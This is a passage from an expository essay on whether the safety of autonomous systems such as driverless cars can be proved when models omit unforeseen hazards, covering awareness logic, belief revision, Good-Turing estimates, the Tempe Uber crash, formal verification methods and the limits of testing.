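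*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) drops this assumption and replaces the single state space with several, each with its own vocabulary. For example, a road may or may not have a person on it, and may or may not have a hole in it. The richest space has four states, one for each combination. A poorer space has only the states "person" and "no person", another has only "hole" and "no hole", and the poorest has a single state that describes neither. Deleting the words that a poorer space lacks turns each state of a richer space into a state of the poorer one, so "no person, hole" becomes "no person".

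Suppose the road has a hole and no person, and the engineer has never thought of holes. The states she considers possible are "person" and "no person" in the poorer space, which lacks the word "hole", so "there is a hole" is neither true nor false there. She does not know that there is a hole, and she does not know that she does not know it, because both statements need that word. The 1998 proof then fails at its last step. "She does not know that she is unaware of holes" is true only in states described using the word "hole", and she considers none of those states possible, so necessitation no longer implies that she knows it.

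The model can also represent several people who are unaware of different things. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, a firm's owner has thought of a possible lawsuit but not of a possible innovation, while a potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. In Schipper's version, each also knows what the other has missed. A verifier can use the same construction to describe a car whose software has no state for holes and work out how the car will behave when it reaches one.

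But Schipper points out that the whole structure, including the richest space, is the analyst's model of the situation. If the analyst has never thought of holes either, they will not appear in any of the spaces. The verifier can therefore represent what the software or a colleague has missed, but not what the verifier has missed.

Heifetz and colleagues also mention Ewerhart's (2001) account, in which someone unaware of an event believes it does not occur. They object that this conflicts with the other formal theories of unawareness. The account still fairly describes how many planners behave. If the probabilities of "bag" and "person" add up to one, the planner will choose the same action as if it had been told there was no hole.

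### The catch-all hypothesis

An engineer who adds "something else" to a list of hypotheses is adding what philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis, which is true exactly when none of the listed hypotheses is. The catch-all makes the list complete, and it is compatible with KU introspection because the engineer does not need to know what the something else is.

The difficulty appears when evidence comes in. Recall the drone for which three sudden drifts in a row made a dented blade over 99% likely, although the real cause was a strap caught on a branch. Suppose the engineers had given "something else" a starting probability of one in 1,000, the same as the dent. To update it, Bayes' rule needs L, the chance that something else would produce three such drifts. After the three drifts, the probability of something else is

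0.001 L / (0.001 L + 0.001 × 0.125 + 0.998 × 0.000001),

where 0.125 is the chance that a dent produces all three and 0.000001 the chance that gusts do. If L is zero, the result is zero, and if L is one, it is about 89%. For a caught strap, L might be close to one, but an engineer who has not thought of straps has no particular reason to choose that value. One workaround is to spread the catch-all evenly over all possible readings, so that it gains probability whenever every listed explanation fits badly. (Some novelty detectors work on a similar idea.) The software may then correctly conclude that something else is going on, without any information about what to do.

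The same gap affects the choice of action. In the night scene with p = 0.002, driving on had an expected loss of 2 and braking a loss of 5. Suppose the engineers now set the chance that the object is neither a person nor a bag at 1%. Driving on still has an expected loss 3 lower than braking in the other 99% of cases, which is an average advantage of 2.97 over all cases. Braking is therefore better only if the loss from driving on is at least 297 higher than the loss from braking when the object is something else, on a scale where hitting a person is a loss of 1,000. If the chance is 0.1%, the difference has to be about 3,000.

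The engineers can therefore use the probability to work out how bad the unlisted cases would have to be to change the decision. But they still need to judge whether the difference is above 297. It may even be negative, for example if the dark shape is a patch of oil and hard braking makes the car skid.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2014) have proposed a decision theory that includes such unknowns. It represents how likely decision makers think they are to discover unknown consequences, and assigns a utility to consequences that nobody can describe and that may not exist. The theory derives both from the person's choices. The utility can reflect how much someone dreads or welcomes the unknown, but it is not an estimate of the damage an unlisted hazard would do to a car.

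### The Tempe crash

The software in Uber's test car had a catch-all label, "other", for unknown objects. According to the NTSB's final report, the software predicted the paths of vehicles and bicycles from a typical goal, such as travelling along their lane, but assigned no goal to "other" objects. It treated them as stationary, and as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

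Each time the woman's label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. 1.5 seconds before the impact, it labelled her "other", its label for objects it did not recognise. That label came with the prediction that the object would not move, so the software predicted that she would stay partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her on the right. But she was walking to the right. When the label changed back to "bicycle" 0.3 seconds later, steering around her was no longer possible.

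The widely quoted statement about jaywalking pedestrians comes from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report written for the investigation. According to the more specific final report, the software could detect and identify pedestrians but did not assign the goal of crossing the road to those who were not near a crosswalk, so it could not anticipate that they would cross. Once a person was crossing, it might still predict their path from their observed speed and direction, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's explanation that the software could not classify such people as pedestrians therefore overstated the problem.

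The final report also contains evidence that people at Uber knew pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks. Uber's test fleet had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and the operators told investigators that they occasionally met such pedestrians, which their training had prepared them for. The city had also put up four signs on the median telling pedestrians not to cross there. Such crossings were therefore an unknown unknown, at most, for the part of the software that predicted people's goals. The NTSB called them an anticipated risk that Uber had not managed adequately. It concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

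Adding the missing goal would not have been enough. The software would have assigned the goal of crossing only to objects it classified as pedestrians, and it never classified the woman as one. Uber later added the goal and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. According to Fortune, the company told the NTSB that the new software would have identified her correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's own claim about a scene its engineers had already studied in detail, and the next omission may be one that neither the operators nor the engineers have noticed.

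### When the list grows

Once engineers have added a possibility to a model, they have to decide what happens to the probabilities already in it. Ordinary Bayesian learning removes possibilities: if the car learns that the object is not an animal, "animal" drops to zero and the remaining probabilities grow in proportion. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose the same rule in the opposite direction. When somebody becomes aware of a new possibility, it takes some probability from the old ones, but the ratios between the old ones stay the same. For any two old possibilities A and B,

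P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B),

where P is the probability before the discovery and P₊ the probability after it.

Suppose the engineers give an object a 0.8 probability of being a bag and a 0.2 probability of being a person, then realize it could also be a hole. If they give "hole" a probability of 0.1, the other two shrink to 0.72 and 0.18, which keeps their ratio at four to one. If they later learn that the object is not a hole, ordinary Bayesian updating restores 0.8 and 0.2. Karni and Vierø derive the rule of keeping the ratio fixed from axioms about choice, one of which is that the ranking of lotteries does not depend on which acts are under consideration. The rule does not determine how much probability to give the new possibility.

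Applying the rule to the probabilities alone can make the car less safe. Suppose the probability of a person was 0.0052, just above the 0.005 at which the car should brake. Adding "hole" at 0.1 lowers it to 0.00468. If the planner still compares this figure with the old threshold, the car will drive on, even though the hole is also a danger. The engineers therefore also have to add the loss from driving into a hole. If the loss from braking is 5 whatever the object is, braking is still better as long as the loss from driving into a hole is more than 3.2.

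Another difficulty is that the new possibility may be evidence about the old ones. Suppose a colleague raises something none of the engineers had considered, that a nearby business might hold concerts after which people walk home across the road. The engineers still don't know whether there is a concert tonight, but they now have a reason to think a person is more likely, compared with a bag, than they had assumed. Keeping the ratio at four to one would ignore this. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) examines whether the rule holds in general. In the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University, Stefánsson says they conclude that the rule is "not generally fitting" and that the arguments for it are not compelling, though they defend a more restricted version. A supporter of the original rule could reply that the engineers also learned something about the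 neighbourhood when they became aware of the possibility, and that only the learning changed the ratio. The two are hard to separate in practice, since people often think of a new hazard because something has happened.

The rule also depends on which old descriptions it applies to. Before the engineers thought of holes, the bag was the only inanimate object on their list, so "a bag" and "an inanimate object" both had a probability of 0.8. A hole is also inanimate, so once they add it to the list, they can't keep the old ratios for both descriptions.

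| Possibility | Before | Keeping bag to person at 4:1 | Keeping inanimate object to person at 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Person | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Hole | not listed | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Steele and Stefánsson state the ratio rule for basic propositions, which contain no logical words such as "not" or "or". This excludes "not a person" but allows "inanimate object". In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results. She thinks we need to consider the attitudes that people are already disposed to have towards propositions they are unaware of. An engineer who had never thought of holes may still have been disposed to treat one as an inanimate object, which would favour the last column.

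In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) replies to Mahtani's cases by splitting the change into two stages: people first revise the set of possibilities they are aware of, then extend their probabilities to the new set. A ratio rule can apply only to the second stage, after the engineers have settled how their old descriptions fit into the new set. A discovery can also remove possibilities, as when engineers find that a camera fault produced every sighting of some supposed object. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the original theory to allow for this.

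### Estimating the probability of unseen kinds

None of these rules estimates how much a list is missing, but a record of past encounters can sometimes be used to do so. I. J. Good published a method in 1953 and credited Alan Turing. The Good-Turing method estimates the total probability of all kinds of event not yet seen by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of encounters. If 10 kinds of event each occurred exactly once in 5,000 encounters on the road, the estimate is 10/5,000 = 0.2%.

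This works because any encounter in the record can be treated as if it were the next one and compared with the rest. Its kind is missing from the rest only if that kind occurred exactly once, which is true of 10 of the 5,000 encounters. An encounter picked at random from the record therefore has a 0.2% chance of being new compared with the others, and the next encounter should have about the same chance. If kind i has probability pᵢ and there are n independent encounters, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once is the sum of n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is exactly the expected total probability of the kinds still unseen after n − 1 encounters.

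The calculation does not require knowing how many kinds exist or choosing a prior probability for them. It also differs from failure-free testing, which draws its conclusions from the absence of failures. But the estimate is rough. If the expected number of kinds seen once is 10, chance alone will produce 5 or fewer, or 15 or more, about 15% of the time, giving estimates of at most 0.1% or at least 0.3%.

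The method assumes that future encounters come from the same distribution as past ones. If a company counts 5,000 encounters in a dry city and then sends its cars to a snowy one, the 0.2% does not apply there. The assumption can also fail in the same city when a new type of scooter goes on sale.

The estimate also depends on how fine the categories are. If they are only vehicles, people and other objects, each will soon have occurred many times, and the estimate will be zero. Separating every posture and item of clothing would make nearly every encounter unique and bring the estimate close to 100%. The categories should therefore reflect differences that matter for the car's decisions. Somebody also has to notice that an encounter is new. In Tempe, a count based only on the software's own labels would have recorded the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and an "other" object, all of which were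 on its list.

The estimate gives the total probability of all unseen kinds but does not identify any of them. A single missing kind is unlikely to account for the whole 0.2%, because a kind that common would occur about 10 times in 5,000 encounters on average, and the chance of never seeing it would be only about one in 22,000. The total almost certainly consists of several rarer kinds, so adding one more state to the model will not remove most of it.

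The count also doesn't measure harm. If an unseen kind causes an average loss of 1, the 0.2% chance adds 0.002 to the expected loss of each encounter. If the loss is as large as that from hitting a person, it adds 2, equal to the total expected loss from driving on in the night scene when p was 0.002.

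## What can be proved when the model may be wrong?

Engineers rarely know that all the assumptions behind a proof hold, but they can choose which ones to make. They can prove that the system chooses sensibly given its beliefs, without proving that those beliefs are true. They can prove that a requirement holds for every model in a range. Or they can state the proof's assumptions about the sensors and surroundings as a separate condition and check it by other means.

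### Proofs about beliefs

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) verify only the part of a system that makes the high-level choices. They write this part as a "rational agent", a program made up of beliefs, goals and plans. The sensor software or the agent's own reasoning adds and removes beliefs, such as "thruster x is broken", and these beliefs may be false.

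A safety requirement on the whole system usually has the form

□ ¬bad,

where □ means "at every future moment" and ¬ means "not". Nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with

□ B ¬bad,

where B means "the agent believes that". At every moment, the agent believes that nothing bad is happening. They make the same change to requirements that something good will eventually happen, so that the agent must eventually believe it has happened. In their view, the crucial thing to establish about a decision-making program is that it never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.

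They make the change because nobody can exhaustively verify a system together with the real world, and because when engineers build a model of the world into the check, its assumptions end up deep in the model's code, where users and even the modellers may overlook them.

The check uses a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a finite-state system and tests whether the requirement holds in each. Dennis and colleagues run it on the agent's actual code. They first list the perceptions the agent can receive. Each time the agent acts, the model checker tries every combination of them, so the engineers don't need to know which perceptions are likely or which ones follow from a given action.

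In the simplest case from Dennis and colleagues, a robot searches a nine-square grid for a person buried in rubble. They used a model checker to prove that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find the person, they had to add three assumptions: the sensors detect a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, the robot is always in the square it believes it is in, and the person does not move. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person might leave each square before the robot arrives.

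A more realistic case concerns satellites that fly in formation. Engineers had tested the agent's software in simulation and on physical test vehicles before anybody tried to verify it. With no thruster failures, the model checker needed 10 seconds and 33 states to prove that the agent eventually believes it is holding its position. The proof assumes that the agent receives a plan when it asks for one and that following the plan brings it into position. When any of the three thrusters could break, the check took an hour and 19 minutes, covered 16,609 states, and proved only the weaker result that the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken.

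Verification also found errors that simulation and testing had missed. In one, the agent had no suitable plan for when it received a report of another broken thruster after already aborting a manoeuvre. The engineers added plans for such cases. Such errors are in the decision-making program itself, and finding them does not require a correct model of space.

The main drawback is that the number of combinations doubles with each added perception that can be present or absent. For one of the stronger satellite requirements, Dennis and colleagues could allow only one thruster to break, because the conditions for the other two made the check too large to finish in a reasonable time.

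In Dennis and colleagues' third case, a cruise control, much of the safety argument remains outside the check. Loos and colleagues had already proved that a car will not hit the one ahead if it accelerates only when the gap is large enough. Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent accelerates only when it believes the gap is large enough, and they assumed that another component correctly calculates whether it is.

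Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second. The following car may accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second before it reacts, and can then brake at 5 m/s², while the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s². The following car needs a gap of about 55 metres. If it is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s², while the car ahead has reached dry road, it needs about 440 metres. Software that still uses 5 m/s² will treat a gap of 60 metres as safe and allow the car to accelerate, which can lead to a collision even though the theorem about the agent's choices remains true.

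The Tempe crash shows the same gap. When the software labelled the woman "other", it predicted that she would stay where she was and planned to steer around her. The plan was safe under that prediction, so a requirement against deliberately unsafe choices would not have ruled it out.

Still, a proof of this kind covers more than the designers foresaw. A hazard nobody has thought of can affect the agent's decisions only through the perceptions it produces, and if these are on the list, the model checker has already tried them. The cruise-control check included a driver who brakes and accelerates at once. Dennis and colleagues note that this may not be as unrealistic as it sounds, since a faulty sensor could report it. The agent will therefore follow its rules when it meets the raised edge of a hole, but it may mistake the edge for a plastic bag and follow the rules for that.

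The list of perceptions can be incomplete. Dennis and colleagues compiled theirs by hand from the code that turns sensor readings into beliefs, and they would like to automate this to avoid overlooking inputs. For the satellites, they left out corrupted messages and messages from unknown or malicious senders.

The researchers would eventually like to prove statements about frequency. In their example, if the sensors are right and the agent's actions work 98% of the time each, they would prove that there is a 97% chance the agent never believes it is in a bad state. Such a proof requires probabilities, which engineers often know only roughly.

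### Proofs over a range of models

An uncertain, or robust, Markov decision process allows a set of transition probabilities, and the interval version gives a range for each. Engineers can use such a model to prove that a requirement holds for all the probabilities in the set, without knowing which are right.

If the requirement is to reach a goal without an accident, the central equation is

V(s) = maxₐ min_p Σ p(s′) V(s′),

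where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. V(s) is the highest probability of success that the system can guarantee from state s. It is 1 in a state where the system has reached the goal and 0 after an accident. Inside the minimum, p is one way of distributing probability over the next states that the intervals allow after action a in state s. The sum is the probability of success if p is the right distribution. The minimum picks the least favourable distribution, and the maximum then picks the action whose worst case is best. To verify a policy that already exists, engineers drop the maximum and use the policy's own action. For requirements about rewards, they add the immediate reward and multiply the sum by the discount factor γ.

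V appears on both sides because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that may follow it. If the task has a fixed number of steps, a computer starts at the last step and works backwards. Otherwise, it starts from a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values barely change.

The minimum is easy to compute. Suppose a car at a junction can clear it, stop in the middle, or collide, and that if it stops, it still has a 50% chance of getting through safely.

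| Outcome | Probability of success afterwards | Interval | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the junction | 1 | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.917 |
| Stops in the junction | 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.080 |
| Collides | 0 | 0.001 to 0.003 | 0.003 |

The computer first gives each outcome its lower bound, which uses up 0.911 of the probability. It then assigns the remaining 0.089, starting with the worst outcome and raising each to its upper bound before moving to the next. The collision gets 0.002 more, the stop gets 0.07 more, and the last 0.017 goes to clearing the junction. The guaranteed probability of success is 0.917 + 0.5 × 0.08, or about 0.957.

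Suppose a car has to make 100 crossings, and each one fails with a probability between 0.001 and 0.003. In the worst case every crossing fails with probability 0.003, so the probability that all 100 succeed is at least 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 74%. This bound holds for every failure rate in the interval, even if the rate changes from one crossing to the next.

If the true failure rate is 0.01, the probability that all 100 crossings succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or only 37%. The engineers could not learn this from their proof, which shows that the probability is at least 74% if the rate lies in the interval. That conditional statement is still correct when the rate lies outside it. They could extend the interval to 0.01, but then they could guarantee only 37%. To guarantee 99%, they would have to show that no crossing fails more than about once in 10,000 attempts.

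Engineers can estimate such intervals from data. Suppose a car fails in 20 of 10,000 recorded crossings. A standard statistical method gives an interval from about 0.12% to 0.31% with 95% confidence, and the guarantee for 100 crossings is then 73%. The 95% means that if engineers collected many sets of data and calculated an interval from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The method assumes that the crossings are independent and that the rate stays the same.

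The confidence has to cover the whole model. If a model has 1,000 unknown probabilities and engineers estimate each with 95% confidence, they can expect up to 50 of the intervals to miss the true value. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 intervals contain the true values, they can raise the confidence for each to 99.995%. The interval in the example then widens to about 0.07% to 0.45%, and the guarantee for 100 crossings drops from 73% to 64%. More data would narrow the intervals again.

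Like the Good-Turing estimate, the interval applies only if future conditions match those in which the engineers collected the data. The structure of the model can also be wrong, and widening the intervals does not add a transition that the engineers left out, such as one from "crossing the road" to "stuck in a hole". Suppose 0.3% of crossings fail from causes listed in the model and another 0.2% end in a hole. The probability that all 100 crossings succeed is then 61%, although the engineers proved 74% for their model.

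The engineers can account for causes of failure they have never thought of by using a coarse category and estimating how often crossings fail for any reason. This works as long as those causes were as common when they collected the data as they will be later. However, they can't tell from this estimate what went wrong or how a different policy would change the result. Their guarantee also depends almost entirely on the recorded crossings, and the proof adds little more than arithmetic.

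### Proofs under a contract

Camera failures are especially hard to model because they depend on the light, the weather and a neural network that nobody can read like ordinary code. Sayan Mitra and his colleagues at the University of Illinois avoid having to model them. As Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes, they first prove that the vehicle's controller is safe assuming perfect perception, then work out how much perception error the controller can tolerate. The resulting perception contract states how far the perception system's output may be from the truth.

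The article compares this to driving with an imprecise speedometer. If it is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver who keeps the needle 5 below the limit will not speed. But if the owner fits larger wheels that make the speedometer read 8 miles per hour too low, a driver who keeps the needle at 45 in a 50 zone is doing 53. The driver's reasoning was sound, but changing the wheels broke the contract that the error would stay within 5 miles per hour.

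Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is driving in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, with 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If engineers prove that the controller keeps the car's estimated distance from the centre below 0.6 metres, and the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.2 metres, the true distance stays below 0.8 metres and the car stays in its lane. If fog raises the error to 0.3 metres, the true distance may approach 0.9 metres and the car may cross the line.

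The contract lets engineers verify the controller without knowing how the neural network works, and replace the network without repeating that proof, as long as the new one satisfies the same contract. It also specifies exactly what they need to measure. The proof of the controller is certain if the network satisfies the contract, but the evidence that it does comes from samples. Mitra says his team gives a statistical guarantee of whether, and to what degree, a particular network meets its bounds.

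Suppose the camera takes 600 pictures during a landing, and the engineers have evidence that each has at most a one in 100,000 chance of breaking the contract. The chance that at least one picture breaks it is then at most 600 times as large, or 0.6%, even if errors tend to occur together. The proof does not cover landings in which a picture breaks the contract, though most of them would probably still end well, since a single bad estimate rarely causes a crash. The one in 100,000 limit also applies only to the conditions in which the engineers took their samples.

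Quanta Magazine reports that the method has been used to prove the safety of lane tracking for cars and landing systems for aircraft. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees by landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. Boeing's simulations had shown better alignment before landing, and the company planned to try the method on an experimental plane. Mitra calls the error bounds the "known unknowns". Dragos Margineantu of Boeing expects that determining the uncertainty in the estimates will be one of the biggest challenges, because in his experience most errors happen when people wrongly think they know something.

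Farrell and colleagues describe what happened when engineers tested a partly proved system on physical hardware. The system was a spacecraft with a camera, a robotic arm and a gripper, which had to find a good place to grasp a piece of space debris and pull it closer without a collision. The engineers wrote 20 precise requirements, verified some parts of the system by proof, and added runtime monitors, which check during operation whether a requirement still holds. They then ran the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had introduced on purpose, but the experiments also revealed gaps between requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation and what the physical hardware could do.

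Whereas a contract for a camera concerns one measurement, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes verifying an advanced AI system's effects on the world. Developers would supply a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

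For the night scene, such a world model would have to describe how people move, how tyres grip and what happens to a car that hits a hole. Each addition fills one gap but brings new assumptions. The advantage over an ordinary safety test is that these assumptions are explicit, so a critic can point to a false one, but only if they think to question it.

### Smith's moonrise and Fetzer's objection

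The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made the general argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a talk about accidental nuclear war. It begins with a false alarm at the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland. On 5 October 1960, the station reported a large number of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. The officers who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York at the time. The moon had risen, and the station's radar was picking up its own signals reflected from it.

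Everyone who designed the system knew that the moon rises, but they had not considered that it would return an echo. Smith sees no reason to think that a proof of the program's correctness would have prevented the false alarm. The program did not fail in terms of the model its designers had used, but that model left out the moon's echo.

Smith distinguishes a program's relation to the model of the world on which its designers based it from that model's relation to the world itself. Program verification concerns only the first relation. Smith writes that there is no theory of the second, and that it is not even clear what one would look like. A model has to leave out most of the world to be usable, but a machine that acts on the model acts in the whole world. In one of his examples, cyclists have trouble with traffic lights that use metal detectors to sense waiting vehicles, because a bicycle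 contains too little iron.

Errors can arise even in the relation between a program and its model. In practice, engineers prove that the program satisfies a specification, which is another formal description that people have written. Smith imagines a program that splits a number C into factors, with a specification that requires two numbers A and B whose product is C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is not what anybody wanted. The engineers then add that neither A nor B may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Because such a proof shows only that two descriptions agree, Smith suggests calling the result "relative consistency" instead of correctness.

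Smith also thinks such proofs are useful, because trying to construct one forces engineers to spell out the model and often reveals mistakes. Verifying the satellite agent had this effect. But he rejects simulation as a substitute for experience of the real situation, because engineers build a simulation from the same kind of model, so it tests only how the program relates to the model. His objection is strongest when the simulator and the proof share assumptions. A simulator someone else built from different data may at least include things the proof leaves out.

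In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which are causal models of those structures. He called a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance "not even a theoretical possibility".

The article caused an uproar among computer scientists. Much of the debate was about the size of the gap between a program on paper and a running computer. The logician Jon Barwise summarised the replies in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* in 1989. Bevier and two co-authors conceded that a physical circuit does not always behave like the logical function it implements, but argued that the difference is too small to matter, and that denying any useful link between the two would make physical science impossible. Dobson and Randell thought that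 advocates of verification had oversold it, and that Fetzer had mistaken a proof for an explanation of why a program works. In their view, a proof is only evidence that the program works, and it rules out certain kinds of error.

Barwise calls the mistake of confusing a mathematical model with the thing it describes the "Fallacy of Identification". He agrees with Fetzer that there is usually no mathematical proof that a model fits. But this is true of all applied mathematics, and people can still have good reasons to trust a model, such as a record of accurate predictions. He sees no special problem with computers, because people build them and understand them reasonably well, which makes models of them better than most.

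His defence is convincing for computers but only partly applies to streets. Engineers design a circuit to behave like the logical function, and factories reject chips that do not, but there is no such process to make pedestrians behave like a Markov decision process. Smith's objection about the surroundings therefore still applies in full to autonomous systems, even if we accept Barwise's answer to Fetzer.

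Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. Paulson, a computer scientist who works on formal proof, asked a colleague what the colleague's team still tests in seL4, the kernel, or innermost part, of an operating system. The team has fully verified what the kernel does, but they still test code that the proof takes for granted, configurations outside the proof, the kernel's speed, and how it works with other software. They also test whether the verified functions are the ones people actually wanted, which addresses the problem of the factors 1 and 14.

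Paulson also notes that researchers who looked for errors in CompCert, a partly verified program that translates C into machine code, found them in its unverified parts. He concludes that people do not seem to find bugs in verified code. If the same is true of autonomous systems, the failures that remain after verification will come from wrong assumptions, and the largest assumptions are about the system's environment.

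### "Provable safety modulo assumptions"

An online exchange about driverless cars brought these positions close together. David Manheim had argued that developers can give a car some provable guarantees by using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formal driving rules. The rules specify, for example, how much distance a car must keep and when it must give way. One rule requires a car to drive so that it would stay at least 50 centimetres from a pedestrian even if it accelerated during its reaction time and only then braked.

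Manheim had claimed that, if everybody follows the rules, such cars will have accidents only when their sensors are wrong. A critic objected that the road may be more slippery than the software assumes, that the software may misread the road's layout, and that real pedestrians do not follow formal rules. Manheim changed "have accidents" to "cause accidents". He said his claim had always been about what a car must do to avoid causing harm, and that ordinary engineering analysis has to deal with matters such as brakes and wet roads.

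Guaranteeing that a car will always stop in time, rather than only that it won't be to blame for a collision, would force it to drive very slowly past parked vehicles. Suppose a car reacts within half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s², and a person may step out from behind a parked van 2 metres ahead. To be certain of stopping 50 centimetres short of the person, the car would have to pass every van at about 8 kilometres per hour. At 36 kilometres per hour, it needs over 13 metres to stop. Rules about responsibility avoid this by making assumptions about what pedestrians can reasonably be expected to do. Somebody must then decide what is reasonable, which is partly a moral and legal question.

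The rules do not excuse every collision with a person who crosses in the wrong place. Even where pedestrians have no priority, a car must brake for those who entered the road at a safe distance. In Tempe, the software had several seconds to react to the woman, so a car that followed this rule would probably have had to brake. But the guarantee would still have depended on the software recognising that she was crossing, which it failed to do.

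Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, objected on more general grounds. Traditional safety engineering works with the failure probabilities of components such as brakes and landing gear. He believes that extending it to perception requires a system that accurately measures its own uncertainty, even about things unlike any it has encountered, and that nobody can guarantee this for a learned representation of the world. Prediction has the same problem, since companies keep selling new kinds of personal transport whose riders move in unfamiliar ways. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would require knowing perfectly what one does not know.

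This argument rests on experience and is not an impossibility theorem. Taken literally, it also sets too strict a requirement. To prove that accidents are rare, engineers need only an upper limit on how often the system fails to recognise an unfamiliar object and on the harm that follows. The system does not have to recognise every such object. But any such limit is a claim about objects that nobody has seen yet, so the proof would have to assume it, which is close to what Dietterich was saying.

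Manheim agreed with the conclusion in general but denied that it undermined his narrower claim. He compared the situation to computer security. Programmers can prove that their code is free of certain known weaknesses, such as writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it. An attacker may still trick an employee into revealing a password, but programmers should still prove what they can about the code. He also agreed that researchers need better ways to reason about hypotheses outside their models.

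Manheim had suggested a narrower approach, in which an unverified AI system drives while a simpler, verified program blocks any action that breaks the rules. Another participant doubted that this would work in practice, expecting the verified program either to block so much that the car could not drive well or to allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim agreed that this was the hardest part of the proposal but did not think it was impossible. He argued that many of the rules come down to limits on speed and distance, which a simple program can check. That is plausible if the program knows where everything is, so much of the difficulty is still in perception.

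Dietterich then proposed that the field rename its goal "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from", and state the assumptions very explicitly. Researchers could then measure progress by how far they shrink those assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and added the phrase to his title. Somebody else suggested the word "guarantee", which has the advantage of not implying proof in everyday use.

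Assumptions are better compared by how many situations they hold in than by their number, since "the model is correct" is a single assumption but a strong one. A proof that assumes only that a person walks at no more than 2 metres per second is an improvement on one that assumes the person stands still, because its assumption holds more often. But weaker assumptions usually support weaker conclusions. For example, raising the upper limit of the failure-rate interval from 0.003 to 0.01 lowered the guarantee for 100 crossings from 74% to 37%.

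The engineers can combine those two figures. Suppose they are certain that the failure rate is at most 0.01, and 90% sure that it is at most 0.003. The probability that all 100 crossings succeed is then at least 0.9 × 74% + 0.1 × 37%, or about 70%. This result uses both proofs, but the 90% has to come from evidence about the road.

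## How much can testing and operating experience show?

Engineers can gather evidence about the road by driving the car and counting its failures. As with counting failed crossings, they don't need a list of hazards to do this.

The simplest case is a test without any failure. Suppose it consists of n independent trials, each of which fails with probability p. The chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, since any higher failure rate would make a clean record less likely than that. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives

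p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

The same formula works for distances if each kilometre counts as a trial. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.99% means replacing the 3 with about 9, as *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) shows.

In an example from Burton and colleagues (2026), a car should average at least 3.85 million kilometres between collisions. To show this with 95% confidence, it has to drive three times as far, about 11.6 million kilometres, without a collision. A car that only just meets the requirement has a 5% chance of doing so, and even a car ten times better has only a 74% chance. A test planned to allow one collision takes about 18 million kilometres.

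Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. To show that software meets a limit of one failure in a billion hours, as critical aircraft software often must, a single computer would have to run for about 340,000 years without failing. The research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). According to its abstract, reproduced in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, fully autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

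American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet must drive nearly 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Showing that it is 20% better takes several billion miles, because the two rates are so similar. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* allows perception errors to cause only between a twentieth and a thousandth as many deaths as human drivers do, partly because perception is only one source of accidents. This stricter limit multiplies the required distance by roughly 20 to 1,000.

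### What the count assumes

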